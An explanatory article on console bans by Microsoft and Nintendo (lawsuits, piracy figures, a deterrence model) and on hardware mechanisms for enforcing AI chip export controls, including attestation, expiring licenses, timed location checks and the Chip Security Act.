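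Nintendo does not seem to have adopted a formal appeal process. After the bans of September 2026, its support page still described the error as a permanent ban, and Edwards found no appeal procedure there. Owners had to call customer service, where different agents might give different explanations, such as illegal software or a faulty server.

### Terms of service and the courts

An owner who can't persuade the maker to lift a ban might go to court, but the terms of service make this difficult. In 2009, EFF objected to Microsoft's broad terms because the company that wrote the rules was also acting as "judge, jury and executioner". EFF noted that almost every online service had similar terms and that hardly anyone had challenged them in court. It was less worried about games than about people losing their email in the same way.

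Abington IP, the law firm that sought clients for a class action in November 2009, objected to the breadth of the bans as well as their timing. It said that "many" of the people affected had nothing to do with piracy, and that a ban also took away unrelated functions such as Netflix, according to GameSpot's *Xbox Live ban class-action suit being mulled*. The second objection is weak for Netflix, which an Xbox 360 received through Xbox Live, but stronger for functions that did not need the service, such as installing games on the hard drive.

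Microsoft answered that it was "well within its legal rights", according to The Register's *Microsoft stands tall over Xbox Live lawsuit threat* (2009). Alexander reports that Whitten, the head of Xbox Live, also defended the company's right to remove cheaters and protect its software partners, the publishers whose games people were copying. The publishers' losses are a reason to act against pirates, but not against someone whose console is unmodified.

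MTLR calculated that the case might be worth $30–50 million if every banned owner joined and recovered the price of one game, but described this as very unlikely. Many owners would also have had to admit modifying their consoles in order to join. Abington had not sued by late November, and there is no sign that it ever did.

Talyancich's lawsuit reached a federal court in Washington state in June 2012. Winnick (2012), in *Xbox Class Sues Microsoft For Blocking Online Access*, described it as a breach-of-contract claim over subscriptions, purchases and credits that Microsoft had not refunded. Talyancich wanted to represent everyone in the United States whose console Microsoft had banned. She also asked the court to stop the bans, but the refund claim was more modest, because Microsoft could have the right to ban a console and still owe its owner for the unused months. The outcome is unclear.

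By then Microsoft had made such lawsuits harder. In December 2011, after a similar move by Sony, it changed its terms so that American owners gave up the right to bring class actions (Caoili, 2011, *New Xbox 360 TOS Seeks To Block Class Action Lawsuits*). An owner who lost a few dollars of unused subscription has little reason to sue alone. Talyancich might have argued that the new terms did not apply to her, since Microsoft had banned her console months before it introduced them.

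In 2014 the chief judge of the same federal court enforced a later version of the terms, sending a subscriber's claims to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the dispute (Pechman, *Order Granting Motion to Compel Arbitration*). That case was about billing, but the terms covered everyone with an Xbox Live account, including people who paid nothing, so Microsoft could have used them against a banned owner too. Still, Milano (2017) reported on a proposed class action in Illinois by a subscriber who wanted a partial refund for the time Microsoft had suspended his account.

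Datel, which made Xbox 360 accessories, got further with competition law. A Microsoft update had stopped Datel's memory cards from working. In April 2010 a California court let Datel's case continue because Microsoft's warranty, license and terms of use were ambiguous about whether owners could use other companies' accessories, according to Morgan Lewis' *Recent California Decision Counsels Caution in Aftermarket Restrictions* (2010). The two companies settled in December 2011, so the court never decided whether the update was lawful.

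In 2025 Procon-SP, a consumer protection agency in the Brazilian state of São Paulo, objected to the clause in Nintendo's new terms that lets the company disable a console. A regulator can challenge a clause like this without waiting for a banned owner to sue. BGR reported that Procon-SP considered the practice abusive but had not taken Nintendo to court, and no outcome has emerged since. Nintendo could give up the power to disable a console and still refuse to let it online, so the objection would not necessarily end console bans in Brazil, as BGR thought it might.

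## How well the bans worked

A console ban might aim to keep modified consoles out of online matches, reduce the copying of games, discourage owners from modifying consoles at all, or protect a big game's sales around its release. It can achieve one of these aims without the others. For example, a pirate who stays offline after a ban no longer affects other players' matches but can play as many copied games as before.

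Nobody appears to have published a controlled measurement of how well the 2009 bans achieved any of these aims. The evidence consists of download counts, resale prices, interviews with people who modified games, and studies of cheating on other services.

### Keeping modified consoles out of matches

The best evidence that bans worked comes from research among cheats. Between November 2010 and May 2012, Meades followed people who modified Call of Duty games on the Xbox 360 (*Infectious pleasures*). They used consoles with replaced system software to host matches under altered rules, such as extra experience points for every kill. Xbox Live detected the counterfeit game software automatically, and Microsoft permanently banned both the console and the account within about three hours.

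The bans turned this kind of cheating into a small business, because a host who expected to lose a console that quickly had to charge players for admission. According to Meades, ordinary players rarely encountered these matches unless they went looking for one and paid.

Then the hosts found a way to keep the modified console offline. They connected it by cable to an ordinary Xbox 360, which picked up the altered settings and took them onto Xbox Live. Microsoft never detected the modified console and so could not ban it. Players who joined a match with the altered settings could carry them into later matches, and one host could affect hundreds or even thousands of people.

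Hosts no longer had to pay for a console, so more people began running these matches, some just to annoy strangers. One host told Meades that he and his friends had run 40 to 50 of them, often from cheap or free accounts, and that he didn't see Microsoft as much of a threat. Activision eventually fixed most of the problem by updating its games. The bans had worked against the first method, but they may have pushed modders towards one that was worse for everyone else. Meades interviewed only nine people, mostly enthusiasts, so the interviews are good evidence of how the methods worked but not of how common they were.

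Some banned players came back on another machine. Netcraft, an internet security company, reported that someone had hijacked the Xbox Live account of Toulouse, the service's head of enforcement, and posted a video complaining of more than 35 console bans. The cheapest new Xbox 360 cost about $200 in late 2009, so 35 would have cost about $7,000. The hijacker may have been boasting, or may have paid much less for used or broken consoles. But the hijacker was also offering to steal accounts for $100 to $250 each, so one or two customers would pay for a new console.

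Removing even a few cheaters can help many players. *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (2020) covers nearly 2 million players of one online game, of whom 6,161, or 0.3%, were banned for cheating. About 60% of players had been in at least one match with a cheater, and 15% had been killed by one. Players who had both seen cheating and been victims of it started cheating more often than chance would predict.

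If cheating spreads in this way, an early ban also prevents some later cheating, which is an argument against holding bans back to issue them in waves. *Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network* (Blackburn, Simha and colleagues, 2011) found a similar pattern on Steam, a PC games store with its own social network. Players with more friends who cheated were more likely to start cheating. But people inclined to cheat may also choose each other as friends, and neither study could fully separate the two explanations.

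These benefits come from banning cheaters. Most of the owners Microsoft banned in 2009 were probably pirates, and removing them did little to make play fairer. It is also unclear what share of modified consoles Microsoft banned.

Xbox Live's membership rose by roughly 40% in the year to November 2009, and Whitten told VentureBeat that the record number of users online at once had doubled. This growth suggests only that the bans did not drive many customers away. Netflix and Modern Warfare 2 are more obvious reasons for it than the removal of pirates.

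### Whether people copied fewer games

TorrentFreak, a news site about file sharing, published yearly counts of the games people downloaded most from BitTorrent, then the main file-sharing network. The lists appear in MCV's *MW2 most pirated game of 09*, Orland's *Call Of Duty* (2010) and The Register's *Videogame piracy figures show decline* (2012). Adding up the top five games for each platform gives these totals, in millions of downloads:

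| Platform | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | 4.13 | 5.40 | 3.89 |
| PC | 13.60 | 18.14 | 17.71 |
| Wii | 4.71 | 5.34 | 5.05 |

In the year after the November 2009 bans, downloads of the top Xbox 360 games rose 31%, compared with 33% for PC and 13% for the Wii. This suggests that the bans didn't greatly reduce copying, because a large reduction should have left the Xbox 360 behind both other platforms.

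The following year, Xbox 360 downloads fell 28%, compared with 2% on the PC and 5% on the Wii. The drop may partly reflect a delayed effect of the bans, but Microsoft had also made copying harder by introducing the AP2.5 disc checks in late 2010 and a new disc format in 2011. The lists for the two years are also hard to compare. All five Xbox 360 games on the 2011 list came out in September or later, so their download counts cover at most four months. The top game of 2010, Dante's Inferno, had leaked before its release, according to Game Informer's *Black Ops Tops Most-Torrented Games List* (2011).

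There is also no figure that covers only the period before the bans. Microsoft had already banned consoles in 2007 and 2008, and the 2009 totals include the last weeks of that year. Martin's *Top 10 torrented games of 2008* gives a single top ten, led by the PC game Spore, and no total for the Xbox 360.

Call of Duty allows a fairer comparison, because a new game in the series came out in early November each year and TorrentFreak counted downloads until about the end of December. Xbox 360 downloads were 970,000 in 2009, 930,000 in 2010 and 830,000 in 2011, while PC downloads were 4.1 million, 4.27 million and 3.65 million. The Xbox 360 figure was 24%, 22% and 23% of the PC figure in those years. Two more years of bans and new disc checks did not visibly change that ratio, though the 2009 game also came out during a ban wave.

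All 970,000 downloads in 2009 took place between November 10 and December 27, according to APH Networks' *Modern Warfare 2 is Most Pirated Game of 2009* (2009). By then the bans had been in the news for days. Many people evidently still wanted a copy, perhaps because they planned to play offline or because Microsoft had already banned them.

TorrentFreak's numbers may not be reliable. In *Distribution of Digital Games via BitTorrent*, Drachen, Bauer and Veitch objected that TorrentFreak had not published its method. They monitored BitTorrent for three months from late 2010 and recorded 12.6 million internet addresses sharing 127 games. They found about 470,000 addresses for Call of Duty: Black Ops across all platforms, while TorrentFreak counted 5.2 million downloads on the PC and Xbox 360 alone.

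The two counts cover different dates, and several people can share one address, but these differences hardly explain an elevenfold gap. If TorrentFreak overcounted every platform by the same factor each year, the comparisons above would still hold, but nobody can check whether it did. Drachen and colleagues' data can't replace the lists because it combines the platforms and covers only one period. Both counts also miss copies that people got from file-hosting sites or on discs from friends.

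People were still widely copying Switch games seven years after Nintendo began to ban individual Switch consoles, even though much better detection backed the bans and TorrentFreak had expected it to put many people off piracy. In July 2025 the FBI seized several sites offering copied games. In a statement published by Nintendo Life, the FBI said the service that the sites' visitors used most had 3.2 million downloads in three months.

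The statement put the loss at $170 million, a figure also reported in Fox 5 Atlanta's *FBI seizes websites in major piracy crackdown in Atlanta* (2025). If that refers to the 3.2 million downloads, it comes to $53 each, close to the full price of a new game. The estimate would then be surely too high, because it would treat almost every download as a lost sale. Some of the downloads were of PlayStation 4 games, and some Switch games probably went to people who played them on a PC with an emulator, a program that imitates the console and isn't affected by console bans. The figures therefore don't show how many copies people played on a Switch, or how many more they would have played without the bans.

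Working copy protection had a much clearer effect than any ban wave. The PlayStation 3 was missing from the 2009 list because, as MCV put it, the console was still free of piracy. Even these rough counts show the difference between a console that couldn't run copied games and one that could.

### What it takes to deter an owner

A simple model helps explain why bans might not put people off. Let *B* be what an owner gains from modifying a console, *c* the cost of doing it, *p* the chance of a ban, and *L* the loss if the ban comes. An owner who cares only about these amounts will modify the console if

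*B* > *c* + *pL*.

If the maker bans only the console, the owner can buy another for a price *R* and sign in with the same account. The owner's loss *L* is therefore the smaller of *R* and *V*, where *V* is the value to the owner of everything the maker can withhold.

Suppose *B* = $300, *c* = $80 and *R* = $200. If a ban is certain, the total cost to an owner who values online play highly is $280. The owner still gains $20, so even perfect detection would not deter them. If the chance of a ban is 50%, the expected cost is only $180.

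These numbers are plausible for the Xbox 360. Digital Trends reported in 2009 that some shops modified consoles for about $100, and people who did it themselves could pay less. At the shop's price, an owner who was certain to be banned would just break even.

The benefit could easily be more than $300. *Outlaw Community Innovations* (Schulz and Wagner, 2008) reports a 2005 survey of 2,256 people on two websites for owners of modified original Xboxes. On average they had about 53 games, only 13 of them originals. If an owner valued each of the other 40 at $7.50, the copies alone would be worth $300. Almost 95% had also installed a program that turned the Xbox into a player for films and music. The respondents were enthusiasts, so a typical owner of a modified console probably gained less.

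Owners who never play online are the hardest to deter. *V* is close to zero for them, and so is *p*, because the maker can't test a console that never connects. They pay $80 for a benefit of $300, however good the maker's detection is.

An owner can also keep two consoles, a modified one for copied games and an unmodified one for online play. Techgage, a technology site, recommended this in 2009 to anyone who wanted to modify an Xbox 360. Doing so costs *c* + *R*, or $280, the same as replacing a modified console that is certain to be banned. An owner thinking only of money would do better to use the modified console online until Microsoft banned it, and buy the second one then. Buying it earlier makes sense for someone who doesn't want to risk the saved games and achievements on the first.

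A banned owner could recover some of the loss by selling the console. GamesIndustry.biz's *Banned Xboxes flood eBay* put the usual price of a banned console at about £50, when the cheapest new one cost £160. Selling at that price would reduce the cost of a replacement to £110, but the owner would have to pay for another modification to play copied games again. Asking prices ranged from £21 to £150, according to The Register's *'Banned' Xbox Live consoles appearing on eBay* (2009).

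DFC Intelligence (2009), a games research firm, pointed out that owners had good reason to sell their banned consoles because the ban applied to the machine. Most of these consoles could probably already play copied games, so the bans supplied cheap modified machines to people who did not mind being offline. There is no record of how many people bought them to play copied games. One banned owner, quoted in The Independent's *Xbox Live boots pirate videogame players*, offered to swap for an unbanned Xbox 360, "modded or unmodded", so the ban had evidently not put that person off modified consoles.

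A maker can increase the loss by moving more of the console's uses onto its servers. In the table below, *B* is $300 and *c* is $80 in every row, and the amounts for *V* are made up. The last row uses the Switch 2's $449 price.

| Owner | *V* | *R* | *L* | Cost with a certain ban | Modifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never goes online | $0 | $200 | $0 | $80 | Yes |
| Sometimes plays online | $100 | $200 | $100 | $180 | Yes |
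| Depends on online play, downloads and updates | $400 | $200 | $200 | $280 | Yes |
| The same owner with a dearer console | $400 | $449 | $400 | $480 | No |

Between the second row and the third, the service becomes four times as valuable to the owner, but the loss from a ban only doubles because a $200 console would restore everything. With these numbers, a ban that is sure to happen deters someone only if *V* and *R* are both more than $220, the difference between *B* and *c*. In the last row both are above $220, and a 55% chance of a ban is enough to cancel the benefit.

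Owners also lose more by staying offline as games and updates move online. A Switch 2 owner who stays offline to avoid a ban still can't download the games on game-key cards. Morris reported that Nintendo claims the right to disable a console altogether, which could raise the loss to the full price of the machine even for people with no interest in online play. But Nintendo would first have to reach the console, and the loss still couldn't exceed *R*.

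To exceed that limit, the maker has to take away something that a new machine doesn't restore. Steam seems to do this because it bans accounts and doesn't let players transfer their games. Blackburn and colleagues observed that a player who abandons a banned account loses every game on it. But the bans they studied applied only to the game in which the player had cheated, and only on protected servers. A player could keep the old account for everything else and buy that one game again on a new account, and so might lose only the price of one game.

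Steam also displayed the ban on the player's public profile. Blackburn and colleagues found that banned players lost more friends than others and were more likely to hide their profiles. Even so, about 720,000 of the 12.5 million accounts they found had a ban, so the prospect of losing friends didn't deter everyone. We can't tell how many people it did deter without a count from a similar service that didn't make bans public.

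Bans should deter cheaters better than pirates, because a banned console can still play copied games offline but can't join online matches. If Microsoft bans a cheater's console after three hours, those hours have to be worth $280, or about $93 an hour, to cover the modification and a new console. Few people would pay that for fun, which explains why the hosts Meades studied charged admission.

On PCs too, stronger defenses have tended to make cheating more expensive without ending it. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) cites research on anti-cheat programs that run at the most privileged level of the operating system. Where these programs were stronger, cheat sellers charged higher subscription prices and their cheats worked less of the time. This is only a correlation, and sellers may charge more for popular games, whose publishers can afford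 better defenses.

### Protecting a game's launch

A ban can help a new game even if it deters people only for a while. Drachen and colleagues found that copying of most games rose quickly, often peaking within days, and had fallen to a fraction of its peak after about 60 days. If a ban wave makes owners nervous for those two months, it covers the period when most copying happens. The hackers' new firmware may arrive too late to affect the launch much.

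Microsoft also punished people who played games before their release date. At a games expo in March 2010, a player asked Toulouse to lift a ban on his account and admitted playing the racing game Forza 3 early. Toulouse refused, saying that "illegitimate pre-release play" led to a permanent ban, according to Hack Curio, a website about hacker culture. The ban applied to the player's account, so he could not have got around it by buying a new console.

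Modern Warfare 2 sold 4.7 million copies in North America and the UK in its first 24 hours and took in $310 million, according to APH Networks. But players had been waiting months for the game, and it might have sold just as well without the bans.

The bans could also have had a real effect that was too small to notice. Suppose they persuaded another 50,000 would-be pirates to buy the game at $60. That would bring in $3 million, less than 1% of the first day's revenue. The bans may also have reduced sales, since someone who wanted the game mainly for its multiplayer mode would have less reason to buy it after losing online access.

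### What would answer the question

Microsoft could have measured much of this itself. It was apparently already delaying bans on some of the consoles it had flagged, so it could have chosen at random which ones to ban first. With 100,000 flagged consoles, for example, it could have banned half immediately, left the rest alone for three months, and compared how much the two groups of owners spent. It could also have counted how many banned owners signed in from a new console and how many modified that one too. If spending typically varied by about $100 between owners, Microsoft could have detected an average difference of about $2 between groups of this size.

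Such an experiment would measure the effect on people Microsoft had caught. To find out whether bans deter others, Microsoft could have sent a warning to a random sample of people with unmodified consoles, then compared how many warned and unwarned owners later modified theirs. Neither experiment would detect people who responded by going offline. To find them, Microsoft would have needed a survey, preferably one that also reached people who had never joined Xbox Live.

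Outsiders could get a partial answer from sales figures. In 2009 the PlayStation 3 did not yet run copied games, so a game's sales on it roughly indicate its popularity apart from piracy. If ban waves helped, Xbox 360 versions of games launched during a wave should have sold better, relative to the PlayStation 3 versions, than those launched at other times. The comparison would need weekly figures for many games, because marketing or an exclusive deal could easily distort the result for any one of them. Researchers could study copying similarly by applying Drachen and colleagues' method to each platform separately, for at least 60 days before and after a ban wave.

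## Attestation, licenses and location checks for AI chips

Unlike game consoles, the most powerful AI chips are ones the US government forbids some buyers to have at all. Since 2022 it has restricted exports of these chips to China and several other countries, but smugglers have kept supplying buyers there. Some researchers and lawmakers want the chips to help enforce the rules after the sale. In one design, a chip has to prove its identity and state before it receives a service. In another, it stops working unless it has a current license. A third design times the chip's replies to messages to calculate the greatest distance it could be from the sender.

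### How restricted chips reach forbidden buyers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that enforces the export controls, can refuse a sale to a forbidden buyer, but it has more trouble tracking a chip after a sale it allowed. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an October 2026 interview with the researcher Jacob Feldgoise, gives two reasons. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but other countries manufacture them, so US police and customs officers rarely have a chance to intervene. The chips also often pass from the designer to a server manufacturer, then to a distributor and then to a reseller, and any of them can divert the chips.

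*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces the likely routes using Chinese government records, trade data and company records. The routes include purchases by universities, shipments through Southeast Asia, and a $4.6 billion chip importer that US officials were already scrutinizing.

Tavenner cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two leading AI supercomputers. The estimate is rough because researchers have to guess how many chips went unnoticed. The more than ten smuggling schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed give only a minimum. The true total would be twice the known one if half the chips went unnoticed, and ten times the known one if 90% did.

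BIS looks for diverted chips using trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from companies and visits to buyers abroad. Much of this evidence concerns transactions, and a visit covers only the chips an inspector can count that day. None of these sources gives BIS a routine way to find out where a particular chip is a year after the sale.

### Attestation before a service

Attestation lets a company decide whether to serve a chip it has never seen. The chip signs a statement about its identity and software, which the company checks remotely. For example, a developer who wants to run an AI model on rented chips without letting the chips' operator copy it can encrypt the model and keep the decryption key on its own server.

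When a chip requests the decryption key, the server replies with a random number. The chip computes a hash of its firmware, then signs the hash and the random number with a private key that never leaves the chip. The developer's server, or a verification service it trusts, checks the signature against the manufacturer's record of that chip's public key and compares the hash with those of approved firmware. If both checks pass, the developer releases the decryption key in a form that only this chip can use. Otherwise, the operator can't decrypt the file.

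A cloud company could require the same exchange before letting a chip join its service, and a chipmaker could require it before supplying a software update. A chip that failed would lose only that service or update, and could still run any other software its owner has.

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, already provides a way to check them. According to the company, its Remote Attestation Service compares a chip's signed report with lists of expected values, called Reference Integrity Manifests. Customers can use the service through Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software, but only for the two latest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to Saturn Cloud's *NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence*. The software can monitor the older Hopper chips but can't attest them, so attestation probably isn't available for many of the chips now held by people who shouldn't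 have them.

Attestation alone does little against smuggling, because a smuggled chip is genuine, usually runs genuine firmware, and so passes the check. Someone also has to notice that the chip is missing and add its identity to a denylist. Even then, a company that trains its own models on smuggled chips doesn't need a decryption key from anyone, so there may be little to withhold from it. Attestation is more useful as a component of licenses and location checks, which both depend on identifying individual chips.

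### Licenses that run out

A regulator has more power if the chip can't run without the regulator's permission. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) works out a minimal version of this idea, which earlier researchers had named offline licensing. The regulator signs a license, and the chip checks the signature.

A license is a small file containing a chip's ID, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with its private key and sends it to the chip's owner, perhaps through the manufacturer. When the chip starts, its firmware looks for a stored license. It checks that the ID matches the chip's, that the license number is higher than any the chip has used before, that the allowance is a sensible amount, and that the regulator's signature is valid. If all four checks pass, the firmware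 records the license number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.

The meter counts down while the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license, and it computes nothing until it has one. A less strict version could slow the chip instead of stopping it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy research group IAPS, mentions that regulators might eventually throttle chips in restricted places.

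The system is "offline" because the chip never has to contact the regulator directly. The owner of an isolated data center can collect its chips' IDs, email them to the regulator and load the licenses by hand.

Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At 2 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for an AI chip, that lasts 500,000 seconds, or just under six days. The table gives the allowance for longer licenses at the same speed, and how many a chip would need to run continuously for five years. The last column shows how long a chip could run on two spare licenses.

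| License period | Allowance (cycles) | Licenses in five years | Time on two spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 days | 1.0 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 316 | 12 days |
| 30 days | 5.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 61 | 60 days |
| 90 days | 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 21 | 180 days |
| 1 year | 6.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 5 | 2 years |

Spare licenses matter more than the one in use, because in Petrie's basic design a chip loses the time left on its current license when it loses power. Suppose an employee unplugs 100 chips on day 12 of their 30-day licenses and ships them to a prohibited buyer. The chips lose their remaining 18 days, and if the employee has no spare licenses for them, they won't start for the buyer. With two spares each, they can run for up to 60 days. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed proof that a chip has used its earlier licenses before they issue more.

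Forfeiting the allowance causes problems for honest owners too, because every restart uses up a license. The chip has to record each used license in memory that the owner can't rewrite, and Petrie expects a chip might have only tens or hundreds of suitable bits to spare. If each license takes one bit, an owner who restarts the chip every week will use up 100 bits in less than two years, however long each license lasts.

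Petrie avoids this problem by having the chip generate a request containing a new random number each time it starts. The regulator signs the request, and the chip then runs for a set period. An old approval won't match the new number, so the chip doesn't need to store anything between starts. But the chip can't restart without a response from the regulator, so customers can't restart their chips if the regulator's system is down.

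An owner could try to escape licensing by installing firmware without the check. The chip should reject altered firmware because the manufacturer has not signed it. Firmware from before licensing does have a valid signature, so the chip also needs a counter that records the minimum acceptable version and never goes down. Even with these protections, if a signed release contains a flaw, an owner who never installs the next release can exploit the flaw for as long as the chip lasts.

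The signing keys are another weak point. Someone who stole the regulator's key could write licenses for every smuggled chip in the world, so Petrie considers requiring signatures from several regulators. Petrie is less worried about physical attacks, such as tampering with the wires that feed the meter, because an attacker might need expensive equipment and would have to repeat the work reliably on thousands of chips.

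Petrie estimated that a manufacturer could produce a proof of concept in three months and deploy the system within a year through a firmware update. Nvidia's published description of its H100 implied that the chip had all of the security features Petrie rated as highly important, although Petrie could not tell how much protected memory the chip had left. There is no sign that Nvidia or anyone else has adopted the design. A firmware update would not reach chips that smugglers have already delivered, because their owners would not install it.

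Licensing is also vulnerable to fraud, which better engineering can't fix. Front companies already lie to get chips, and they could lie again to get licenses. Regular renewals would at least force them to keep lying, and if an inspector found chips missing, the regulator could stop renewing the licenses for those chips.

### Timing a reply

The third design relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place nearby sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a signed reply that proves its identity. The server times the exchange, and if the reply comes quickly, the chip can't be far away.

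If the round trip takes a time *t*, the chip needs at least *s* to sign its reply, and signals travel at speed *v*, then the distance *d* to the chip satisfies

*d* ≤ *v*(*t* − *s*) / 2.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows for up to 100 km of distance. Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the question. Even if the chip signed the reply instantly, it is within 1,000 km. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore and the rest of mainland China is farther, so the chip is not in China. Even with a special link that carried signals at the full speed of light, the limit would be only 1,500 km.

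An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near, while a slow one proves very little. If the same chip took 30 milliseconds to reply, it could be anywhere within 3,000 km, whether in southern China or in Malaysia on a congested line. The server can send many messages and use the fastest reply, and using several landmarks can narrow the area.

A smuggler can't put an ordinary computer next to the landmark to answer for a chip in Shenzhen, because the computer lacks the chip's private key. If the computer forwards the message to Shenzhen for signing, the reply takes as long as it would without the computer. To fake the location, the smuggler would have to extract the key from the chip, so the check is only as secure as the chip's protection of its key.

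AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains why satellite navigation isn't an easier way to locate chips. People can fake the signals, and data center walls often block them.

Slow signing can also distort the measurement. If a chip takes 3 milliseconds to sign and the server doesn't account for it, the permitted distance grows by 300 km. That matters little in Malaysia, but Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply within 1.4 milliseconds, including signing time, to show that a chip was not in China. Checks in countries close to a restricted destination need nearby landmarks and an accurate figure for the signing time.

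A chip that fails a check keeps working. In most versions of the proposal, the failure produces only a report, and an official decides whether to investigate.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 to help data center operators monitor their chips' power use, temperature and faults. Nvidia called it an optional service. Operators install a program that sends measurements from their servers to Nvidia's cloud. The program's source code is public, so operators can check what it sends.

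The measurements can also indicate where a chip is. Nvidia uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at their authorized locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). But the software can only monitor chips, so if Nvidia discovered its chips in China this way, it could not switch them off, though it could probably use the data to work out how they got there, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out.

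A smuggler would not choose to install such a program. On November 30, 2026, with Congress scrutinizing its compliance with export controls, Nvidia announced that it would make the software compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The software was already monitoring more than 100,000 chips by Nvidia's count, Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. That is less than a quarter of the number smugglers may have taken into China in two years. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

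Nvidia can enforce the rule by refusing to do business with companies that don't comply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers there had to join the monitoring program to qualify as official partners. A salesman for a company that supplies Nvidia servers in Malaysia told Martin that his company would gladly promise to install the software if this helped its customers get approval for chips. Companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia have a strong incentive to comply, but a buyer who gets chips from a smuggler and expects nothing from Nvidia afterwards does not. The rule could still make it harder for a smuggler to use a neocloud as a source.

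### How useful location checks would be

The most thorough public assessment of location checks is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Feldgoise wrote with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen in September 2026 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. They asked whether each method was accurate, secure, independently verifiable and repeatable by an official. They judged that only timed replies and physical inspections met all of these criteria. Satellite navigation, guesses based on the networks a chip connects to, inventory software, video inspections and having owners mail in their chips were not secure enough, and some had other faults too.

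To compare the two remaining methods, inspections and timed replies, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different assumptions. Inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. This result shows which method is better value, but not whether either is worth the money. CSET still wants inspections as a supplement, because a failed check shows only that something may be wrong, and someone then has to investigate in person.

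CSET concluded that timed checks would have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The checks would give investigators leads and force smugglers to spend money evading them. Feldgoise told Tavenner that this might deter some smuggling, but that nobody could know how much. The researchers also warned that location checks had serious shortcomings that others had paid too little attention to.

Location checks have limited precision. Voltgrid News reported that CSET puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, or roughly a third of a millisecond in the round trip. Officials could use a check to establish that a chip is somewhere around Kuala Lumpur, but not to reliably detect a move from its owner's data center to a smuggler's warehouse across town. Many chips smuggled to China probably start with a move like that.

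A location check also requires the chip to respond. Smugglers can keep chips offline and still train models on them, and legitimate owners' chips also go silent when they are in storage, under repair or on isolated networks. Suppose BIS tracks a million chips, and smugglers have diverted 20,000 of them and taken those offline. If 2% of the others are silent in a given week, about half of all silent chips are smuggled, and investigators have a good list of leads. If 10% of the others are silent, the share falls to 17%. Patterns would help investigators, since 500 chips from one delivery that go silent on the same day are more suspicious than 500 that go silent one by one.

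A chip will also pass a location check even if a forbidden customer is using it over the internet. Chinese companies, for example, can rent time on chips in other countries. BIS tried to address this with separate rules in November 2026. According to Martin, they require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

Companies may not report their own customers or themselves, so CSET proposes that a single body keep a record of where every chip should be, even after several resales, and compare it with the measurements. Otherwise, a front company that bought chips to divert them might be the one responsible for reporting them missing. CSET also wants an independent organization, certified by BIS, to run the servers. At first, companies could use any method that met the criteria, and BIS could require a specific one later, after seeing how the methods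 worked.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some of this. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* lists regular check-ins with a server as one mechanism the Act might involve. The Act would also require exporters to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with their chips.

The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 lets the Commerce Department choose how to verify whether chips have been diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the act becoming law, Commerce must require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure,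 including "periodic on-site audits", so Commerce could satisfy the act without requiring chips to cryptographically sign anything.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits could be announced in advance, which would let an owner hide the evidence. This is a good point, though the wording would also allow Commerce to order surprise visits. Rehman also thinks a year is too long, but Commerce could act sooner, since that is the maximum.

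In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add the act and two other measures on chip exports to the annual defense bill. The Chinese government denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed, and he gave it on December 3 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). On the same day Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to Scott's committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

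The act was not yet law a few days later. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026), dated December 7, reports that Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the defense bill with the export measures in it. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the act has a good chance of becoming law if it stays in the final text.

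Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's main supporters in the House, has proposed going further by stopping unlicensed chips from starting up, Reuters reported in May 2025. This would be much closer to Petrie's design than to a location check.

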